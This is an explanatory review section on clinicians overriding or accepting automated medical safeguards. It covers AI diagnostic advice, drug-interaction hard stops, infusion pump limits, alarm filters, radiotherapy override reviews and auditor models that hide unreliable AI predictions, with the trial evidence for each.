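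In the same experiment, time limits made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, and the AI reduced that loss. Some earlier studies found that hurried people rely more on automation, while others found that they rely on it less.

### From judging a case to stopping a machine

Participants in diagnosis experiments must answer every case, so they have to decide to accept wrong advice. Someone supervising an insulin controller or an automatic ventilator usually isn't asked for a decision, and can accept a wrong dose by doing nothing, because the machine keeps acting unless they intervene. These experiments may therefore understate how often people fail to stop a machine. The cancers that the AI did not flag come closest to this situation, since readers had to find them without a prompt.

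A nurse who overrides a correct stop is like a physician who rejects correct advice, but the rates from these experiments do not apply to interlocks. The dermatology system was right seven times out of eight, while real interlocks may be right far less often, like the hypothetical pump whose warnings were correct less than 1% of the time.

Mistakes also have different consequences on a ward. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study lost 10 points for either kind of mistake, but a missed overdose may kill a patient, while a needless stop may waste only a few minutes. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, with all the information on the page. A nurse at a pump may have only seconds, and may have to look for an order or call a pharmacist to find out whether the warning is right.

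Few of these experiments let participants gather more evidence, which is often the best response to a doubtful warning. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* is an exception. Participants first check each chest X-ray for a collapsed lung on their own, and can say they are unsure. They then see the AI's markings and decide whether to order a more detailed scan.

Two other designs come closer to controlling treatment. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive care physicians examine six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin and patient data, and prescribe fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for the next hour. They then see a safe or unsafe recommendation from an AI. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians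 choose an insulin dose alone, then with a dose suggested by a learned model, and finally with an explanation as well. The researchers scrambled the explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians. In both tasks, a clinician still makes each dosing decision before the patient would receive anything. A closer test would have a controller already delivering a drug while the clinician did other work, and would measure how long the clinician took to notice an error.

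Reliance on a machine may also weaken the skills a person needs to overrule it, as Bainbridge's theory predicts. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found bowel growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the decline.

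Some evidence from real clinics suggests that harmful advice gets past the people meant to check it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinicians' final notes. This is close to the 50% of wrong recommendations that Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted, although some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they saw the advice. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and its researchers attributed no serious harm to the AI.

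## Trials of changes meant to prevent harmful overrides

Clinicians in the diagnosis experiments both rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice, so a remedy for one error can make the other worse. Researchers have tried making overrides harder, making warnings more accurate, reviewing overrides afterwards and withholding advice that is probably wrong. Most of these remedies apply to rule-based systems, and few studies measured whether they reduced harm to patients.

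### A near-hard stop on a dangerous pair of drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some still prescribed them together. A randomised trial of a stronger measure began in August 2006 at two of the university's hospitals (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*).

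The trial included 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians. For half of them, the ordering software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because it was deliberately inconvenient to override. The other half of the clinicians continued to receive the pharmacist's phone call.

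The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the near-hard-stop group, and on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared in the control group. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the two groups still differed at the end.

By this measure, the alert succeeded even if a clinician reordered the drug after 15 minutes or gave up on a drug the patient needed. Monthly safety checks found four patients whose treatment had been delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but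 the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the warfarin delays. It included an instruction to call the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgently needed, but for clinicians ordering warfarin, the only instruction was to discontinue the antibiotic. Clinicians whose patients needed both drugs might not have realised that the pharmacist could also approve the warfarin.

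Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had checked how many patients who received both drugs later bled. The alerts in the near-hard-stop group concerned 52 patients. If the difference of 44 percentage points applied to patients as well as alerts, the block prevented about 23 of them from receiving both drugs and disrupted treatment for four. By this rough estimate, the block was worthwhile only if preventing about six combinations avoided more harm than one disruption caused.

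After the trial, the hospitals went back to relying on the pharmacist's call. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### Restrictions on tests and dispensing cabinets

An override can be essential even if staff use it fairly often. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a restriction on tests for a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Staff overrode the restriction 289 times, most commonly for critically ill patients with sepsis and for patients with liver disease who could not stop taking laxatives. Laboratories ran 248 of these tests, and 26 were positive. Without an override, those 26 patients might have waited longer for treatment. A one-in-ten chance of a treatable infection is a good reason to test a very ill patient, so the 222 negative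 tests were not necessarily mistakes.

The restriction reduced testing by 28%, and the recorded infection rate fell by 58%, from 3.54 to 1.48 per 1,000 patient days. This is one of the few results here that concerns illness rather than staff behaviour, but it is limited evidence because a hospital that tests less will record fewer infections even if just as many patients are ill, and there was no control group.

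The evidence on restricting dispensing cabinets consists mostly of recommendations. After the Vanderbilt death, in which a nurse found a paralysing drug by typing two letters, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices urged manufacturers to require at least five letters before a cabinet lists any drugs. One manufacturer agreed to consider this, and another agreed to consider requiring as many letters as it takes to isolate a single drug.

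A five-letter search would separate Versed from vecuronium, but not hydromorphone, a powerful opioid, from hydrocortisone, a steroid. The second manufacturer's design would separate those too. Either change would slow searches and make spelling mistakes more of a problem, which matters most in an emergency. A longer search also doesn't help a nurse who types a brand name into a cabinet that recognises only generic names, so the Institute recommends that cabinets search brand and generic names at once.

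The Institute also advises hospitals to allow overrides for only a few drugs and to require a witness for certain removals. For paralysing drugs, it recommends sealed emergency kits and a screen where the nurse enters why the drug is needed, without "Other" as an option, and whether the patient is on a ventilator. But many cabinets cannot block removal based on the answers, so a nurse who expects the screen could learn to click through it.

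The Institute based this advice on the accident and on reports of similar errors, and it gives no figures for how much any of these steps reduces errors. A shorter override list would almost certainly reduce overrides, but a hospital would also need to check whether it slowed emergency treatment or led nurses to borrow drugs from other patients' supplies.

### Setting better limits on pumps

Before the neonatal unit in Helsinki introduced its pump limits, Kuitunen and colleagues used the unit's error reports to choose which mistakes to test. Staff had reported 601 medication errors and near misses in two years, of which 21 involved a wrong infusion rate. Staff explained how the mistake had happened in 11 of these 21 reports. Six were misplaced decimal points and two were mix-ups between the rates of two drugs. The researchers therefore tested tenfold errors and mix-ups, and added twofold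 and fivefold errors to represent smaller mistakes.

The limits caught every tenfold error but only 38 of the 64 smaller ones, and they missed most of the mix-ups. There were no false alerts, but the test could not have produced any, because the correct doses it used were all usual ones and the limits were at least 10% above them. On the ward, false alerts would occur when infants need unusually high doses. Kuitunen and colleagues recommend studying the alert logs after introducing the limits, which could show how often this happens.

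*Smart pumps and random safety audits in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Bergon-Sendin, Perez-Grande and colleagues, 2015) compares how staff at a unit in Madrid used their pumps before and after a set of changes. The researchers checked the pumps on randomly chosen days and shifts without telling staff why. After the first round of checks, the unit installed new software, updated the drug library and trained all its doctors and nurses. It also lowered the default limit for the pressure alarm, which can warn that fluid is not flowing freely into the vein.

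| Setting | 2012 (52 checks) | 2014–15 (160 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct infusion rate | 98.1% | 100% |
| Correct volume to infuse | 50.0% | 83.8% |
| Appropriate pressure limit | 1.9% | 82.5% |
| Everything correct | 0% | 73.1% |

Nearly all the infusion rates were already correct, so the improvement came mainly from the pressure alarm. The new default probably accounts for part of the improvement, since nurses no longer had to correct a limit that was far too high. The audits did not cover night shifts or measure injuries.

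According to the pumps' own logs, however, staff recorded the drug's name for only 46% of the 44,924 infusions in 2014, so the drug limits did not apply to the rest. Some of the other infusions may have been fluids or platelets, which the unit also gave through these pumps.

Staff tried to exceed a hard limit 532 times, almost always with fentanyl or the sedative midazolam. Bergon-Sendin and colleagues conclude that the changes prevented overdoses. But the attempts occurred in 11% of midazolam infusions, which seems too many to be typing errors alone. The limit may have been too low for some infants, or nurses may have been using a high rate to give a quick extra dose.

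Testing warnings in normal use can also expose mistakes in the software. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts for two newer drugs that prevent clots. The alerts checked the reason for treatment, the patient's kidney function and other medicines. Of 243 alerts, 16 (6.6%) were false because the patient's record was incomplete. The team also found and fixed design or programming errors in two types of alert. The 6.6% covers only false alerts caused by missing data, so it does not measure how many alerts were clinically unnecessary.

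### What an alarm filter can afford to miss

A filter silences alarms that are probably false, but it will usually silence some real ones too. Whether patients benefit depends on how staff respond to the alarms that remain. Suppose staff act on a share *r* of real alarms before the filter and a share *r*′ afterwards, and the filter lets through a share *k* of the real alarms. Staff will catch more hazards only if

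*k* × *r*′ > *r*

The hypothetical pump gave 95 real warnings and 9,990 false ones. A filter that removed 90% of the false warnings and 5% of the real ones would leave about 90 real and 999 false. If staff had been acting on 4% of real warnings, the filter would help if they then acted on more than 4.2% of those that remained. If they had been acting on 90%, they would have to reach about 95%. The same filter could therefore do harm on a ward where staff already act on most real warnings, even if it helps on one where they ignore most of them.

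The 2026 study of a learned model that detects people getting out of bed gives real figures for this calculation. The stricter alarm threshold removed more than 80% of the false alarms, but it also silenced the alarms for about 7% of the real events that the looser threshold had detected. To make up for this, staff would have to act on about 8% more of the remaining alarms, which seems achievable if they had been ignoring many of them. In the cancer-symptom simulation, however, one threshold silenced every nausea alarm, so no improvement in response could make up for it.

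Changing an alarm for one patient can remove many alerts, but it can also hide a new problem. Drew and colleagues suggested that nurses could have raised the heart-rate limit to 150 for the San Francisco patient with the irregular heartbeat. With that limit, the monitor would have given no warning if bleeding had raised the patient's heart rate to 145. Such a change therefore needs a time limit, or a nurse who checks whether it still suits the patient.

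Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that filtering alerts before they reach physicians can reduce the number physicians see but add work for other people. If a pharmacist does the screening, a hospital should count the pharmacist's time and mistakes as well as the physicians' overrides.

A model's accuracy can also change after a hospital has tested it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a risk model used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration whose predictive value fell over time as false positives increased. A learned filter could deteriorate in the same way, and staff would find it hard to notice the hazards it missed because it would have silenced the alarms. A hospital could detect this by reviewing a random sample of silenced alarms.

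### Daily review of overrides in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy patients return for many sessions, so a review the next morning can correct a mistake before it is repeated. *Using a daily monitoring system to reduce treatment position override rates* (Yu, Magnelli and colleagues, 2022) reports seven years of experience at the Cleveland Clinic, whose main campus treated 140 to 150 patients a day.

Therapists had to write down a reason for every couch override, and a second therapist had to confirm it. If the couch was more than 2 centimetres beyond its limit, they also had to go back into the room and investigate. Each morning, software sent a list of the previous day's overrides to the therapist in charge of each machine and the physicist responsible for it. These two checked how far each couch had been out of position and whether the therapist's explanation made sense.

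Overrides fell from 11.2% of treatment sessions in 2012 to 1.6% in 2018. Loosening limits can also reduce overrides, but the clinic had tightened many of its limits. Recorded positioning errors fell from 0.019% of sessions in 2012, or about seven errors, to 0.004% in 2017 and none in 2018. If the true error rate had been the same in 2012 and 2018, the chance that all seven errors would have occurred in 2012 is less than 1 in 200.

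It is much harder to say which change reduced overrides. The clinic also cut the number of tolerance tables from 18 to 6 and began using fixed positioning devices for more patients. In 2017 it replaced all its machines with ones that could all take a three-dimensional scan before treatment. Yu and colleagues believe the daily report helped most, but they had no comparison group. Overrides rose when the new couches sagged differently, until the clinic corrected the planned height by half a centimetre. Some earlier overrides may also have come from poor reference positions rather than careless therapists.

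The review probably reduced errors as well as overrides, but the study does not show that it reduced injuries. None of the recorded errors caused medically significant harm, partly because staff found them early. In 2012 there were more than 600 overrides for every recorded error, so most of the overrides the clinic eliminated were probably harmless.

A review after treatment cannot protect the patient from the first mistaken session. One misplaced session delivers about 3% of the dose in a course of 35 equal sessions, but 20% in a course of five. At the Cleveland Clinic, a physician and a physicist had to approve the images before any treatment given in a few large doses.

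The clinic's experience is also a reason to keep couch limits even when imaging is available. In one incident, someone matched the images correctly but then accidentally dragged them out of alignment, so the couch moved to the wrong place. A position limit can catch this mistake because it does not depend on the images.

### Withholding unreliable AI advice

If clinicians cannot tell good advice from bad, one solution is to hide the advice most likely to mislead them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an experiment that tested this idea with a machine-learning model for diagnosing torn knee ligaments. Forty clinicians each read 200 scans with and without the model's advice, two weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the advice. In the 8,000 assisted readings, the advice led clinicians to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and abandon 132 correct ones.

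The clinicians had seen examples of the model's mistakes beforehand, and the screen showed the model's confidence in each diagnosis. Even so, wrong advice accounted for nearly half of their remaining errors, and those interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them. The researchers identified the range of outputs in which the model's advice misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that hiding the advice in this range would have prevented about 55 of the 132 diagnoses in which clinicians were misled (42%).

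That estimate is probably too favourable. The researchers chose the range using the same readings they tested it on, and they substituted each clinician's unaided answer wherever they hid the advice. In practice, a clinician might take a missing recommendation as a sign that the scan was difficult, or that it was normal. Hiding all advice within the range also removes any that is correct.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar approach in emergency departments. One learned model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care, or which would return within 30 days. A second model, called an auditor, predicted when the first was likely to be wrong or uncertain, and hid the first model's predictions in those cases. The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from hospital records and simulated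 how the clinicians would respond to the model.

The simulated clinicians always accepted the model's prediction for certain patients, such as those who were elderly or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for the others. They changed their decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had predicted. When the model was more accurate than the clinicians, the combination of clinicians, model and auditor outperformed clinicians alone and did not increase the differences in error rates between groups of patients. When the clinicians were more accurate, their decisions alone were at least as fair as the combination's.

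Under these rules, clinicians never accepted a reassuring prediction, so the simulation could not test whether hiding false reassurance would protect patients. It could detect the mistake of hiding a correct warning, because a clinician who had underestimated the patient's illness would then not change the decision. Brown and colleagues describe simulation as a way to screen ideas before a costly trial, and say more research is needed on how hidden predictions affect clinicians' trust and decisions.

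Another approach is to ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the advice. The *AI Consilium* trial suggests that good advice can help without this step, but it does not establish whether the step protects against bad advice. Asking first also takes time. A nurse using a pump always enters a dose before seeing a warning, so the usual problem with interlocks may be that users are too attached to their first decision, rather than that they think too little for themselves.

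### Why trials count overrides instead of injuries

Serious injuries are rare, so most of these studies measured what staff did instead. If one treatment session in 10,000 caused an injury and a remedy halved that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the Cleveland Clinic's 2018 rate of about 45,000 sessions a year, that is more than ten years of treatment for each group.

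Researchers can measure outcomes closer to patient harm without waiting that long. They could record confirmed errors, as Yu and colleagues did, or look for treatment delays, as the Pennsylvania researchers did. Both are more common than serious injuries and are better indicators of safety than an override rate. If the Pennsylvania researchers had looked only at reordering, the trial would have appeared almost completely successful.

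There is also little evidence that the wider safeguards hospitals place around AI reduce injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that researchers have demonstrated many ways AI can cause harm but know much less about which safeguards prevent it. They describe their own proposed controls as "testable safeguards" rather than an established safety standard.

### The case for and against hard stops

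The best argument for hard stops is that people override most weaker warnings, as they did with the soft limits on infusion pumps. The Pennsylvania block changed prescribing much more than a pharmacist's phone call did, and a phone call is already more demanding than a message on a screen. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found support from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt the prescriber.

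A hard stop can also bring in someone with different information. The definition of a hard stop in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) includes alerts that a user can get past only with a third party's approval. A pharmacist asked for approval may know of a safer drug. But as the opioid approvals in Columbus showed, requiring approval helps only if the pharmacist is willing to refuse.

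The main argument against hard stops is that many overrides are right. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers judged 63% to 100% of drug-allergy warning overrides appropriate, depending on the study. If a hospital made all of these warnings hard stops, most of the orders it newly blocked would be ones reviewers considered justified. For drug-interaction warnings, the range was 0% to 95%, so a hospital has to choose which drug combinations to block.

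Hard stops also cause more harm when the approver is slow or the instructions are unclear, and staff may find a workaround if they encounter them often. According to the trade publication TechTarget's report on the review by Powers and colleagues, two studies found that staff accepted hard stops well, and one attributed this to how rarely the stops appeared. The review also warned that systems designed without user testing are more prone to errors.

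Strom himself favoured using hard stops very sparingly, in situations such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. A hard stop is much more suitable there than for warfarin with the antibiotic, because acne treatment can wait and there is hardly ever a good reason to proceed. Some patients need both warfarin and the antibiotic, so blocking that pair is defensible only if a pharmacist can lift the block within minutes, including at night, and the message explains how to get approval for either drug.
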